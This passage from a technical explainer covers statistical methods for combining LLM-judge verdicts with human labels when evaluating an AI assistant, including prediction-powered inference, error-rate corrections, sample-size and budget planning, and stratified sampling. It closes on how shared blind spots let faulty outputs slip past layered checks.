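
where the covariance measures how far the two verdicts rise and fall together. For the shop's judge, the best weight is about 0.7, which gives a pass rate of 71.4%, a standard error of 2.5 points and an effective sample size of about 344. For the judge with 60 disagreements, the best weight is about 0.3 and the standard error is 3.1 points, so that judge does no harm but hardly helps.

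Even an unlimited supply of machine verdicts can multiply the effective sample size by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human and machine verdicts. At the shop, ρ is about 0.65, so grading a million answers instead of 10,000 would raise the effective sample size only from 344 to 349.

In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested the weighting on models that predict how mutations affect a protein. They used another prediction model as the automatic rater and laboratory measurements in place of human labels. The unweighted correction did worse than the measurements alone, while the weighted one raised the effective sample size by about 50%. The weight fell to zero when the automatic rater's predictions had no correlation with the measurements, and a mediocre rater still gave a 10% gain.

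The underlying idea, called control variates, is much older and comes from simulation. If a quantity is hard to measure but correlates with one whose average is known, the known average can remove some of the noise. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, applied it to scores such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. They also allowed for disagreement between human raters. If γ is the variance between raters on the same output divided by the variance between outputs, the most the effective sample size can grow is by a factor of

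(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

where ρ is now the correlation with the average verdict of many people. When people judged the overall quality of summaries, γ was about 1, so even a perfect automatic score could only have doubled the value of each label. When people instead edited the summary until it was good, and the amount of editing served as the score, γ fell to 0.36 and the ceiling rose to 3.8. But each of those labels cost 40 cents instead of 15.

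In practice, the savings in human labels were only 7% to 13%. For one question-answering system, the correlation between ROUGE and human judgment was 0.31, and more than half of the distinct answers in that test were correct but had low ROUGE scores. Chaganty and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method could guarantee a lower variance with the same scores, so reducing it further required better scores or less noisy labels. LLM judges have since provided much better scores.

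### Correcting by the judge's error rates

Another correction comes from medicine. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen described how to estimate the number of people with a disease from an imperfect test whose error rates are known. For the shop, the relevant rates are the share of good answers that the judge passes (134 out of 140, or 95.7%) and the share of bad answers that it passes (22 out of 60, or 36.7%). If θ is the true pass rate, the judge should pass

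0.957θ + 0.367(1 − θ)

of all answers. It passed 80%, and solving for θ gives

θ = (0.80 − 0.367) / (0.957 − 0.367) = 73.4%

The standard error is about 3.7 points, which is larger than it would be using the human labels alone. The method uses those labels only to estimate the judge's two error rates, and does not use the fact that people passed 70% of a random sample. Dividing by 0.59 then magnifies any errors in the estimated rates. If a judge passes good and bad answers at nearly the same rate, the divisor is close to zero and the result is almost useless.

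Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has a higher variance than even the unweighted prediction-powered estimate unless the judge is perfect. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the weighted prediction-powered estimate has the lowest variance any well-behaved method can reach.

The methods were then compared on votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 judged 414 to 494 comparisons for each of three pairs of models, and the methods could use the human votes on a random 10% of those comparisons.

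| Method | Width of the 90% interval for the win rate | How often it contained the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | – | from 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the judge and the pair |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 points | 100% |
| Prediction-powered, unweighted | 35 to 44 points | slightly over 90% |
| Prediction-powered, weighted | 27 to 30 points | about 90% |

An interval 76 points wide is almost useless for estimating a win rate. The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to use only the 41 to 49 human votes. That should give an interval roughly 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges don't seem to have helped at all here. They were weak, and there were too few votes to estimate either the weight or the margin of error well.

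According to a summary of the conference version of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the prediction-powered approach is often but not always more reliable than Rogan-Gladen. Rogan-Gladen can do better when, for example, the labels are old. Suppose the shop keeps last month's 200 labels, and this month the true pass rate drops to 50%. If the judge still passes 95.7% of good answers and 36.7% of bad ones, it will pass 66% overall. Subtracting last month's 8-point correction gives 58%, which is too high, while the Rogan-Gladen formula gives 50%. This works only if the judge's two error rates have stayed the same, which the shop can't confirm without new labels.

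When labels are very scarce, it may be worth accepting a little bias in return for less noise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. At best, this reduced the average squared error by about 9%, or by about 30% when the method also treated the judge's confident and doubtful verdicts separately.

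### Is the system good enough?

Sometimes the shop only needs to know whether its assistant meets a standard, such as giving fewer than 35% bad answers. Suppose the shop accepts a 5% risk of approving an assistant that doesn't meet the standard. With 200 human labels alone, it could approve the assistant only if people marked at most 29.4% of the sampled answers as bad. They marked 30% as bad, so the shop couldn't approve the assistant.

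*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit on bad answers into a limit on the share of answers the judge fails. The shop's judge fails 63.3% of bad answers and 4.3% of good ones, so if exactly 35% of answers were bad, it would fail about 25% of them all. The test then subtracts a margin of 4.1 points for chance, including the chance that the 200 labels gave the wrong error rates. The shop can therefore approve the assistant if the judge fails less than 20.9% of the 10,000 answers. The judge fails 20%, so the assistant passes.

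Nearly all of the margin comes from uncertainty about the judge's error rates. If the shop knew them exactly, the margin would be only 0.7 points. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap and found it in every practical method they tried. They also found that if the judge is poor, their test can be less likely to approve a good system than human labels alone, and that prediction-powered tests are generally more sensitive. With a limit of 33%, for example, the shop's converted test would narrowly reject the assistant, while the prediction-powered estimate, 28% bad answers with a standard error of 2.6 points, would be low enough to approve it. The converted test is less sensitive, but it shows which of the judge's error rates is causing the problem.

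These tests rely on approximations that can be poor in small samples. Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets. Imagine starting with $1 and betting, before each human label, that fewer than 10% of outputs are bad. One suitable bet multiplies the money by 1.05 when the output is good and by 0.55 when it is bad. If exactly 10% are bad, the average multiplier is

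0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1

so the money isn't expected to grow, and with more bad outputs it is expected to shrink. The chance of ever reaching $10 is then at most 10%. A team that does reach $10 can therefore declare that fewer than 10% of outputs are bad, with at most a 10% risk of being wrong. With this bet, 48 good outputs in a row would be enough.

Park and colleagues bring in the judge by replacing each human verdict with a prediction-powered one, which also uses a batch of outputs that only the judge has graded. They run many versions of the bet, each giving the judge's scores a different weight between 0 and 1, and after each round they shift money towards the weights that have earned the most. In a simulation, the money settled around a weight of 0.9 when the judge was right 99% of the time, 0.5 when it was right 90% of the time, and 0 at 70%. They proved that when the tolerated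 risk is small enough, this method needs no more human labels on average than a test without the judge.

They also used it to look for the smallest compressed version of a language model that lost no more than 10% of its performance. Relying on the judge's average alone led to models that exceeded this limit. A test that always gave the judge full weight stayed within the limit, but could lead to a larger model than human labels alone would have allowed.

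### Probabilities instead of verdicts

A judge returns "pass" whether it gives an answer a 51% or a 99% chance of being good. The formulas above work just as well if m is that probability, which doesn't need to be calibrated because the human labels correct its average error.

*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) compared hard labels with probabilities from three language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. The task was to estimate differences between groups, such as how much more hate speech one platform has than another. With the unweighted correction, using probabilities reduced the error by 3.4% to 20.8% in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Without any human labels, probabilities did better in only five of the nine.

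On the protest reports, the models reduced the error only when their probabilities were used instead of their hard verdicts. Human labels alone gave an error of 5.19 points. Adding the models' corrected hard verdicts raised it slightly, to between 5.21 and 5.40, while using probabilities lowered it to between 4.38 and 4.53.

Probabilities helped less with a more elaborate method that learns from the human labels how to use the model's output. On two of the datasets, they still reduced the number of human labels needed by about 6% to 12%. The reduction is modest, but keeping the probabilities takes almost no extra work if the judge can provide them.

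### The factor-two limit

Dorner and colleagues proved that, for pass-or-fail verdicts on randomly chosen outputs, no unbiased method has a lower variance than the weighted prediction-powered estimate. No such method can therefore multiply the effective sample size by more than 1/(1 − ρ²). They also proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's rate of agreement with the reference labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated system's pass rate, so the judge can at most double the effective sample size under those conditions.

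The condition is roughly that the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 outputs right. A judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time but provides no information. Another judge with the same 90% agreement also makes 100 mistakes. In the most favourable case, it catches all 100 bad outputs but also rejects 100 good ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. With any other mix of the 100 mistakes, the gain is smaller.

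The factor-two limit doesn't apply to the shop's judge, which agrees with people 86% of the time, while the assistant passes about 72%. The judge makes roughly half as many mistakes as the assistant, and a more general version of the theorem puts the ceiling at about four times the human labels. The actual gain was only a factor of 1.7. The same judge will become less useful as the assistant improves, and if the assistant reaches a 90% pass rate, the factor-two limit will apply.

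Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain on MMLU and MT-Bench for models from 2024 and earlier. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the gain came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU it was often much lower, and exceeded two only when the strongest models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Using Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised all the gains and also took Llama 3 70B slightly above two. The theorem still applies to newer judges because it depends only on how the judge compares with the system. Whoever evaluates the newest model will usually have no better model to use as a judge.

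There are several ways around the limit. Judging can be much easier than doing the task, for example when the judge has a reference answer. A team may have enough data to train a specialised judge, or may be using a large model to evaluate a small, cheap one. The theorem also assumes random sampling and an unbiased estimate. Sampling some groups of outputs more heavily can help a little, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests with leading models, the judge still rarely more than doubled the value of the labels.

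Head-to-head comparisons usually fall outside the theorem too, because two similar systems each win about half the time and most judges agree with people more often than that. But the correlation between a judge's verdicts and people's is often low, which limits how much the judge adds to the human labels. A judge whose errors are equally common in both directions needs about 85% agreement with people to double the value of the labels. The automated grader for *GDPval* agreed with experts 66% of the time, so it would increase that value by only about 11%.

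### Savings in practice

The table gives the gains measured in studies, expressed as increases in effective sample size. Some figures are converted from reported costs, standard errors or interval widths.

| Study | What it measured | Cheap rater | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaganty and colleagues | Summaries and answers to questions | Text-similarity scores | 8–15% |
| Boyeau and colleagues | Accuracy of image classifiers | The classifiers' own confidence | about 50% |
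| Boyeau and colleagues | Relative strength of 20 chatbots | GPT-4o mini | 20–25% |
| *PRECISE* | Relevance of search results | Claude 3 Sonnet | 62% |
| *The RAT* | Correctness of answers based on retrieved documents | GPT-4o mini | 17% |

The largest of these comes from Amazon. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) adapts prediction-powered inference to search, where people label individual results but the score is for the whole query, such as the share of the top four results that are relevant. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports that adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 queries to 30 human-labelled queries reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50. The same reduction would have taken about 18 more human-labelled queries. The judgments cost $946, or roughly $50 for each labelled query saved, but judging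 only 3,000 queries worked nearly as well and would have cost about $47.

Amazon then used the method to rank three versions of a live search system from 8,400 machine judgments and 100 human labels, which took experts two hours. A test on real customers confirmed the order, and the winning version raised daily sales by about 4%. The judge alone couldn't separate the three versions because it overrated all of them. This is good evidence against relying on the judge alone, but weaker evidence that the judge added much to the 100 labels, since a random guess would put three versions in the right order one time in six.

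von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, found almost no benefit. They evaluated systems that look up documents before answering, and added 5,000 verdicts from GPT-4o mini to 200 human-labelled answers. The average error in the estimated share of correct answers went from 2.32 points to 2.30, and the 95% interval narrowed only from 12.5 points to 11.5. The judge passed 88% of the correct answers but also 43% of the wrong ones. They used a statistical model of the judge's errors instead of a prediction-powered estimate, but a judge this lenient would have helped little with either.

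Whether the machine verdicts are worth paying for depends on what human labels cost. With the best weighting, the shop's 10,000 verdicts are worth about 144 human labels. Grading all 10,000 answers with Gemini 3.8 Flash would cost $123. The 144 human labels would cost $58 from the crowd worker, at 40 cents per answer, or about $2,400 from the specialist.

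## How many human labels are needed, and where should they go?

The number of human labels needed depends first on how precise the estimate has to be. Suppose about 70% of the shop's answers fully solve the customer's problem, and the shop wants an estimate within 5 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. Without a judge, that takes 323 human labels on randomly chosen answers. Getting within 2.5 points takes four times as many, because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. A judge lowers both numbers, and the shop can calculate by how much before the reviewers start.

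### A formula for the sample size

Kim begins with n*, the effective sample size that the evaluator wants. The judge then grades N outputs, and people label a random n of them. R² is the share of the variation in human labels that the judge's scores explain, the same quantity as ρ² in the formulas for the corrected average. Kim gives an equation for the variance of the estimate, and solving it for n gives

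n = n* × N(1 − R²) / (N − n* × R²)

Suppose an evaluator wants the precision of 200 human labels and has a judge with an R² of 0.7. If the judge grades 2,000 outputs,

n = 200 × 2,000 × 0.3 / (2,000 − 140) = 64.5

so 65 human labels are enough. If it grades only 400, people have to label 93. As N grows, n falls towards n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here, and no number of machine ratings can take it lower. The judge's scores leave 30% of the variation unexplained, and only human labels can reduce the error from that part.

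Extra machine ratings save far fewer human labels when the judge is poor. In another of Kim's examples, the goal is to match the precision of 100 human labels. Having the judge grade 400 outputs instead of 200 cuts the human labels needed from 33 to 25 if its R² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if its R² is 0.1.

For the shop's judge, R² is about 0.43. If it grades all 10,000 answers, the formula gives these numbers:

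| Margin of error (95%) | Human labels alone | With the shop's judge |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 81 | 47 |
| ±5 points | 323 | 188 |
| ±2.5 points | 1,291 | 784 |

The weak point is R², because the shop has to estimate it from earlier data or from a pilot, a small first round of labels. Kim warns that the judge may look better in a pilot than it really is, because the pilot is small or unrepresentative. If the evaluator in the first example plans for an R² of 0.7 and the true figure is 0.5, the 65 labels will give the precision of only 126 labels, not 200. Such mistakes are likely with small pilots. When the estimate from 50 pilot labels is 0.43, the true R² could easily be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6.

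Kim advises planning with a deliberately low R², or checking how n changes over a plausible range of R² values. Planning for an R² of 0.5 would have meant collecting 106 labels, a precaution that adds little expense unless each label needs a specialist such as an oncologist.

### The cheapest mix of people and machines

Kim's formula takes the number of machine ratings as given. If those ratings also cost money, the evaluator has to decide how many to buy. Angelopoulos and colleagues worked out the best way to split a fixed budget between human labels and machine ratings.

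Let c_h be the price of a human label and c_g the price of a machine score. V is the variance of the human labels, and M is the average squared difference between the human and machine scores, which for pass-or-fail verdicts is just the share of outputs the judge gets wrong. If the judge scores T outputs and people label a random share p of them, the corrected average has

variance = (V − M + M/p) / T

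and the whole exercise costs T(c_h p + c_g). A budget of B therefore covers B/(c_h p + c_g) outputs. Putting that in place of T and multiplying out gives

variance × B = constant + c_h(V − M)p + c_g M/p

Of the two terms that contain p, one rises as people label a larger share and the other falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

p = √( (c_g/c_h) × M/(V − M) )

Suppose a human label costs 1 unit and a score from the machine judge costs 0.01. Suppose also that half of the outputs are good, so V is 0.25, and that the judge is wrong on 10% of all outputs. Then p, the share of outputs that people label, is √(0.01 × 0.1/0.15), or about 8%. A budget of 500 units covers 5,455 outputs, of which people label 445. The variance is half of what 500 human labels alone would give, so the same precision without the judge would cost nearly 1,000 units.

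The exact rate turns out not to matter much. The table shows other ways to spend the same 500 units.

| Share that people label | Outputs scored | Human labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16,667 | 333 | 1.76 points |
| 4% | 10,000 | 400 | 1.63 points |
| 8.2% (the best rate) | 5,455 | 445 | 1.59 points |
| 16% | 2,941 | 471 | 1.62 points |
| 50% | 980 | 490 | 1.89 points |
| 100%, no judge | 500 | 500 | 2.24 points |

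Halving or doubling the best rate barely changes the standard error, so a team with only a rough idea of its judge's accuracy can still get most of the benefit.

The judge is no longer worth paying for when M exceeds V × c_h/(c_h + c_g). In the example, that happens at an error rate of just under 25%. The limit falls as the evaluated system improves, because V shrinks. If 95% of outputs are good, V is 0.0475, and a judge that errs on 5% of outputs no longer helps this estimate. Giving the judge's scores less weight, as in the weighted correction, loosens the limit but can't help much.

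At real prices, grading every answer with an automatic judge can be worse than using no judge. Suppose the shop has $200 to spend. A crowd worker labels an answer for 40 cents, and Gemini 3.8 Flash grades one for 1.23 cents, with the same 14% error rate as the shop's judge. Grading all 10,000 answers would leave $77, enough for 192 human labels and a standard error of 2.7 points. Spending the whole budget on human labels would buy 500 of them and reduce the standard error to 2.0 points. The best mix is to grade about 1,800 answers and have people label a quarter of them, which gives a standard error of 1.9 points, only slightly better than using no judge. If the labels come from a specialist at nearly $17 per answer, the best share of graded answers to label falls to 4%, and using the judge cuts the variance by about 31% compared with spending the same money on human labels alone.

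### Asking more often where the machine is likely to be wrong

A fixed rate gives an easy refund question the same chance of human review as a confusing one. In the active version, the chance depends on the output. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that it should be proportional to the size of the machine's expected error (the square root of the expected squared error), up to a cut-off, and that people should label every output above the cut-off.

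To keep the average unbiased, each human correction is weighted by the inverse of the output's chance of being selected for labeling. A correction to an output with a 5% chance of selection counts 20 times.

If the judge in the previous example instead errs on 2% of one half of the outputs and 18% of the other, its average error rate is still 10%. The best plan is then for people to label 3.7% of the easy half and 11% of the hard half, so a ninefold difference in error rates leads to only a threefold difference in labelling. For the same 500 units, the variance is 18% lower than with the best fixed rate, provided the evaluator knows which outputs are in which half.

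The cut-off applies when some outputs are so unpredictable that the proportional rule would give them a probability above 100%. For those outputs, the human label replaces the machine score. There is no formula for the best cut-off, but a computer can find it by trying a range of values.

The main danger is an overconfident judge. If the judge seems almost certain about an output, the rule may give that output a 1% chance of human review. If a person does review it and disagrees, that one correction counts 100 times, which moves the average by 2 points in a set of 5,000 outputs. An underconfident judge does less damage because the rule only sends people more outputs than necessary.

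The biggest saving in the experiments came from estimating how often a GPT-4 model beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena data. Active sampling reached a typical error of 5 points using about 40% of the budget needed with the expensive rater alone. But the expensive rater was also a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose verdict was the majority of ten answers. The cheap rater was a small Gemma model trained to predict those verdicts, and predicting another language model is probably easier than predicting people. Angelopoulos and colleagues also took the settings for the sampling rule from comparisons between other chatbots, so this test did not include the expense of finding them.

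Results were weaker in the tests with human labels. In AttributedQA, people judged whether a system's answer was correct and whether its cited document supported it. Both the fixed rate and the active rule beat human labels alone there, but the active rule did only slightly better than the fixed rate. On ImageNet, which contains labelled photographs, the two did about equally well. On Seahorse, which contains human-rated summaries, the cheap rater was so weak that even perfect knowledge of its errors would have brought only a small gain.

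On several of the other datasets, knowing the cheap rater's errors exactly would have helped considerably, but its confidence didn't indicate where it was wrong. The fixed rate is the safer choice until a team has checked that its judge's confidence indicates where the judge is wrong.

### Dividing the outputs into groups

A simpler way to use the judge's scores is to sort the outputs by score into groups, called strata, and decide how many human labels each group gets. The final estimate weights the average human label in each group by the group's size, as in the audit.

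Suppose the shop sorts its 10,000 answers by the judge's score and has 200 human labels to spend.

| Judge's score | Share of answers | People would pass | Labels in proportion to size | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 95% | 120 | 87 |
| Middle | 25% | 50% | 50 | 83 |
| Low | 15% | 10% | 30 | 30 |

The last column follows a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. Each group gets labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the human labels in it. People nearly always pass the high-scoring answers, so a few labels are enough for that group, while the middle group needs more labels than it would get based on size alone.

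With 200 labels drawn at random from all the answers, the standard error would be 3.2 points. Sorting the answers into groups and sampling each group in proportion to its size lowers it to 2.3 points, and the best allocation lowers it to 2.1. Most of the reduction comes from the sorting, which requires no knowledge of how people will vote in each group.

In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) divided outputs into ten groups by the machine's scores, then applied the prediction-powered correction with a separate weight for those scores in each group. They used the machine's confidence to estimate the best allocation of human labels across the groups. On the Seahorse summaries, 300 human labels with this method gave about the same precision as 600 human labels alone. The machine raters were models from before 2024,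 so the figure is dated, but the method doesn't depend on them.

Kim's figures for the benefit of groups are much smaller. Suppose a judge has an R² of 0.8 on one half of 1,000 outputs and 0.3 on the other, and the target is again the precision of 200 labels. The best plan takes 94 labels, 33 from the first half and 61 from the second, while labeling both halves at the same rate would take about 101. Across all the combinations Kim tried, unequal rates saved at most 12.9% of the labels, with R² values of 0.8 and 0.1. With 0.6 and 0.3, they saved barely 2%. Poorly chosen unequal rates can also be far worse than a single rate. In the first example, taking 150 labels from the first half and 45 from the second would reach the same precision with 195 labels, more than twice the minimum.

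The two sets of figures are compatible because they have different baselines. Fisch and colleagues compared their whole method with human labels alone. Kim compared two designs that both use the judge's scores and differ only in their sampling rates.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) made the most careful attempt to separate these effects, in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They took datasets that people had already labelled in full, revealed only the labels each method selected, and compared the result with the true average. The data covered three collections of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems from AttributedQA. In the main tests, each method received labels for a quarter of the outputs.

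The reference method was to sort items into ten groups by machine score, allocate human labels in proportion to group size, and take a weighted average of those labels with no correction. On the preference data, forming the groups cut the average squared error by 7% to 38%. With the groups in place, the best possible linear correction cut it by only another 1% to 5%, whereas corrections without groups had cut it by as much as 38%. Grouping and correcting mostly use the same information, so a team that does one well gains little from adding the other.

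Unequal allocation was riskier. When Liu and colleagues set each group's quota from the judge's confidence, the squared error fell for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, with changes ranging from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the judge gave almost perfect scores to a group of answers that people accepted only 77% of the time. Because the judge was so confident, that group's quota fell from 25 labels to 5, even though people's verdicts on it varied considerably. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 tests, and making them milder reduced it in 20. A team that wants unequal quotas should therefore keep them fairly close to proportional.

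More accurate averages don't guarantee better rankings either. With 100 labels per system, the confidence-based quotas put the wrong system first among the 19 in 14% of trials, compared with 10% for proportional quotas. A ranking depends on errors in the estimated differences between systems, and reducing the error for most individual systems may not reduce those errors.

### Judges at different prices

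Many teams can choose among several automatic judges as well as human raters. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal et al., ICLR 2026) extends the corrected average to this case. Its method, MultiPPI, needs the price of each combination of raters and an estimate of how strongly the raters' scores vary together. It then calculates how many outputs each combination should score and how much weight each score should get.

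One possible result is a chain of corrections. If m₁ is a good, expensive judge, m₂ a cheap one and h the human label, the estimate is

(average of h − a·m₁ over a few outputs) + (average of a·m₁ − b·m₂ over more) + (average of b·m₂ over very many)

where a and b are weights. People correct the good judge, the good judge corrects the cheap one, and the cheap one covers the most outputs.

Cowen-Breen and colleagues tested MultiPPI with 250 human labels on Chatbot Arena comparisons, varying the budget for judging by Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the simpler methods, using Flash alone was best with a small budget, but using both judges was better with a large one. Using Pro alone was never the best choice, because it cost more than Flash and its verdicts matched people's no more closely. MultiPPI beat every simpler method at every budget, shifting from Flash towards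 both judges as the budget grew.

A second test, on mathematical solutions, varied how long Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason before giving a verdict. Short reasoning was the better choice on a small budget and long reasoning on a large one. Longer reasoning made the verdicts more accurate but not generally less biased, so human labels were still needed even with the longest reasoning.

More judging has limited benefit when the set of human labels is fixed. In a third test, on the accuracy of biographies, the reference labels came from repeated Gemini verdicts. As the judging budget grew but the number of reference labels stayed at 250, the 95% intervals began to miss the true value about 1 percentage point more often than they should. With 1,000 reference labels, the problem went away.

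*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) considers how to allocate queries to an LLM judge, but not human labels. The judge can give a different score each time it grades the same answer, so the method first queries it equally often about every answer, then uses the remaining queries on the answers whose scores vary most. On 1,000 answers, 50,000 queries, including about 20,000 in the first round, gave about the same worst-case error as 100,000 spread evenly. The method estimates the judge's average score more accurately, but it does not correct a consistent bias, such as overrating long answers.

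*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several judges. It proves that all the money for a given answer should go to the judge with the lowest price multiplied by variance. Suppose judge A costs 1 cent per score with a variance of 4, and judge B costs 5 cents with a variance of 1. The products are 4 and 5, so the money should go to A. Five cents buys either five scores from A, whose average has a variance of 0.8, or one score from B, with a variance of 1. The proof assumes that every judge is right on average. If that is false, the rule can favour a cheap judge that makes the same mistake every time, because its scores have almost no variance.

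A small set of human labels can guard against this. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, use such a set to choose the judges for a panel. They drop judges that add nothing to those already on the panel, and stop adding judges when the improvement on the labelled set falls below a threshold. Judges that improve the panel overall evaluate every output, while specialists evaluate only the kinds of output where they help.

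### Pilots and the cold start

Most of these designs have a cold-start problem because they depend on numbers that a team doesn't have before the first labels come in, such as how often the judge errs and on which outputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried borrowing these numbers from a related evaluation, and also tried having the expensive rater label the first 200 outputs to estimate them. Borrowing gave the larger savings. A team that tests a new version of the same assistant every month can usually borrow from last month, but a team with no history and a budget of 200 labels would use them all on the initial estimates.

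The start-up labels still count towards the final estimate, but using them to decide how to allocate the remaining labels may not be worth the trouble. Liu and colleagues spent at least a fifth of the label budget on start-up labels and used them to set the quotas for the rest. For all 19 question-answering systems, these learned quotas did worse than quotas based only on the judge's scores, which need no start-up labels. Averaging the two kinds of quota beat the score-based quotas for 17 of the 19 systems, typically with a 7% lower squared error. On the preference data, however, averaging did better in only one of eight comparisons.

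Using a pilot to allocate labels can also bias the result. If people happen to agree on all the pilot answers in one group, the rule treats that group as easy and assigns it few further labels, so the pilot keeps a large weight in the group's average. In groups where the pilot labels varied, later labels reduce the pilot's weight. For the averaged quotas, 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

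A better reason to run a pilot is to find out whether the instructions work. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to documenting LLM judges, points out that pilots often expose guidelines that are ambiguous or miss something important, before a team spends much money. If the shop rewrites its instructions after a pilot, it should leave the pilot labels out of the final average, because the pilot labelers were answering a slightly different question.

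A sensible plan for a first evaluation is to pilot about 50 answers to fix the instructions, then sample from each score group in proportion to its size. The number of groups should suit the budget. One of the preference collections had four kinds of task, so using ten score groups per task made 40 groups, and most of these got only two of the 100 labels. Using five groups per task gave a lower error. The labels from this first evaluation then provide the numbers needed to plan the next.

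### A reviewer's week

At two minutes per answer, one reviewer can read 240 answers a day, or 1,200 in a 40-hour week. Some sampling methods can exceed this limit because they control only the expected number of labels. If each of 10,000 answers has a 2.4% chance of selection, the average is 240, but the actual number will exceed 240 almost half the time and 260 about one time in ten. RobustASI, an active method that Liu and colleagues tested, went over its budget in about 48% of runs. MultiPPI and fixed quotas per group keep to a hard limit.

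If there are still too many answers to read, reviewers can shuffle the list before they start. If they read in order of arrival and stop at 240, they will never see the evening's answers, which may come from different customers with different problems. A busy season doesn't require more labels for the same precision, because precision depends mainly on the number of labels and hardly at all on their share of the traffic. But more traffic does bring more doubtful cases, in which customers are waiting for an answer.

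In the earlier example, the judge flagged 900 of 9,400 answers and was wrong about 30% of them, compared with 3% of the rest. Reading all 900 and auditing 300 of the others takes one reviewer's whole week. The shop could divide the same 1,200 labels differently:

| Flagged answers read | Other answers read | Wrong verdicts corrected | Margin of error for the judge's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
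| 900 | 300 | 279 | ±1.7 points |
| 600 | 600 | 198 | ±1.2 points |
| 266 | 934 | 108 | ±1.0 points |

The last row follows Neyman's rule, which gives the most precise estimate. The allocation in the first row corrects 171 more mistakes a week, worth about $3,400 at $20 each, so the shop would need a strong reason to prefer the extra 0.7 points of precision. A hospital that had to prove its judge's error rate to a regulator might have such a reason.

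This suggests setting aside time in the week for the audit first, at the smallest size that still answers the shop's question, because the first few hundred labels reduce the uncertainty far more than the next few hundred. Doubtful cases come next, starting with the most doubtful and stopping at the cut-off from Chow's rule. If reading a flagged answer has a 30% chance of preventing a $20 mistake, it is worth about $6, while reading a random unflagged answer is worth 60 cents plus whatever it adds to the audit.

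Retraining the judge is harder to fit into this order because its benefit comes later and is uncertain. *A Scalable Pipeline for LLM-Teacher Distillation Labeling* (2026) describes a loop in which people score some outputs and the team trains a judge on those scores, then tests it on human scores left out of training. If agreement is too low, the team repeats the process. The paper reports no results for the human part of the loop, but it gives a useful way to decide whether the loop is worth building, by comparing the cost of running an LLM on each item with how much the human-trained judge improves on the best untrained one.

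Suppose 1,000 extra training labels would raise the R² of the shop's judge from 0.43 to 0.6. To match the precision of 200 human labels, an evaluation would then need 81 instead of 116, so it would take 29 evaluations to save as many labels as the training used. If retraining also cut the error rate on unflagged answers from 3% to 2%, the shop would have 85 fewer wrong verdicts a week, a reduction worth $1,700. Since 1,000 labels from the crowd worker cost $400, the shop could recover that cost much sooner through better verdicts.

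The shop can add its labels on doubtful cases to the training data right away, since it has already paid for them. It can train on audit labels only after using them to measure this month's judge, because a judge will look better on answers it was trained on. The audit labels can then help train the next judge, which next month's audit will test on answers it wasn't trained on.

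## Why can a faulty model pass every layer?

The usual argument for combining layers is that each one catches what the others miss. Anthropic compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from safety engineering. Every slice has holes, but if a fault gets through one, the next should stop it.

Combining layers works very well if they miss different bad answers. Suppose the shop's automatic checks, LLM judge and reviewers each miss 20% of bad answers, and their misses are unrelated. All three then miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of bad answers, so 8 of every 1,000 get through.

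Now suppose that 10% of bad answers are invisible to all three layers, perhaps because they cite a plausible policy that nobody thinks to look up. Each layer still misses 20% overall, which means it misses 11.1% of the bad answers it has any chance of catching. The share that gets through is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ = 10.1%

or 101 of every 1,000. Tested one at a time, the layers look exactly as good as before. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would catch only one more bad answer.

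In this example, the correlation between any two layers' misses is 0.44, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Researchers have measured similar correlations between AI judges, and sometimes between AI models and people.

### How far errors are shared

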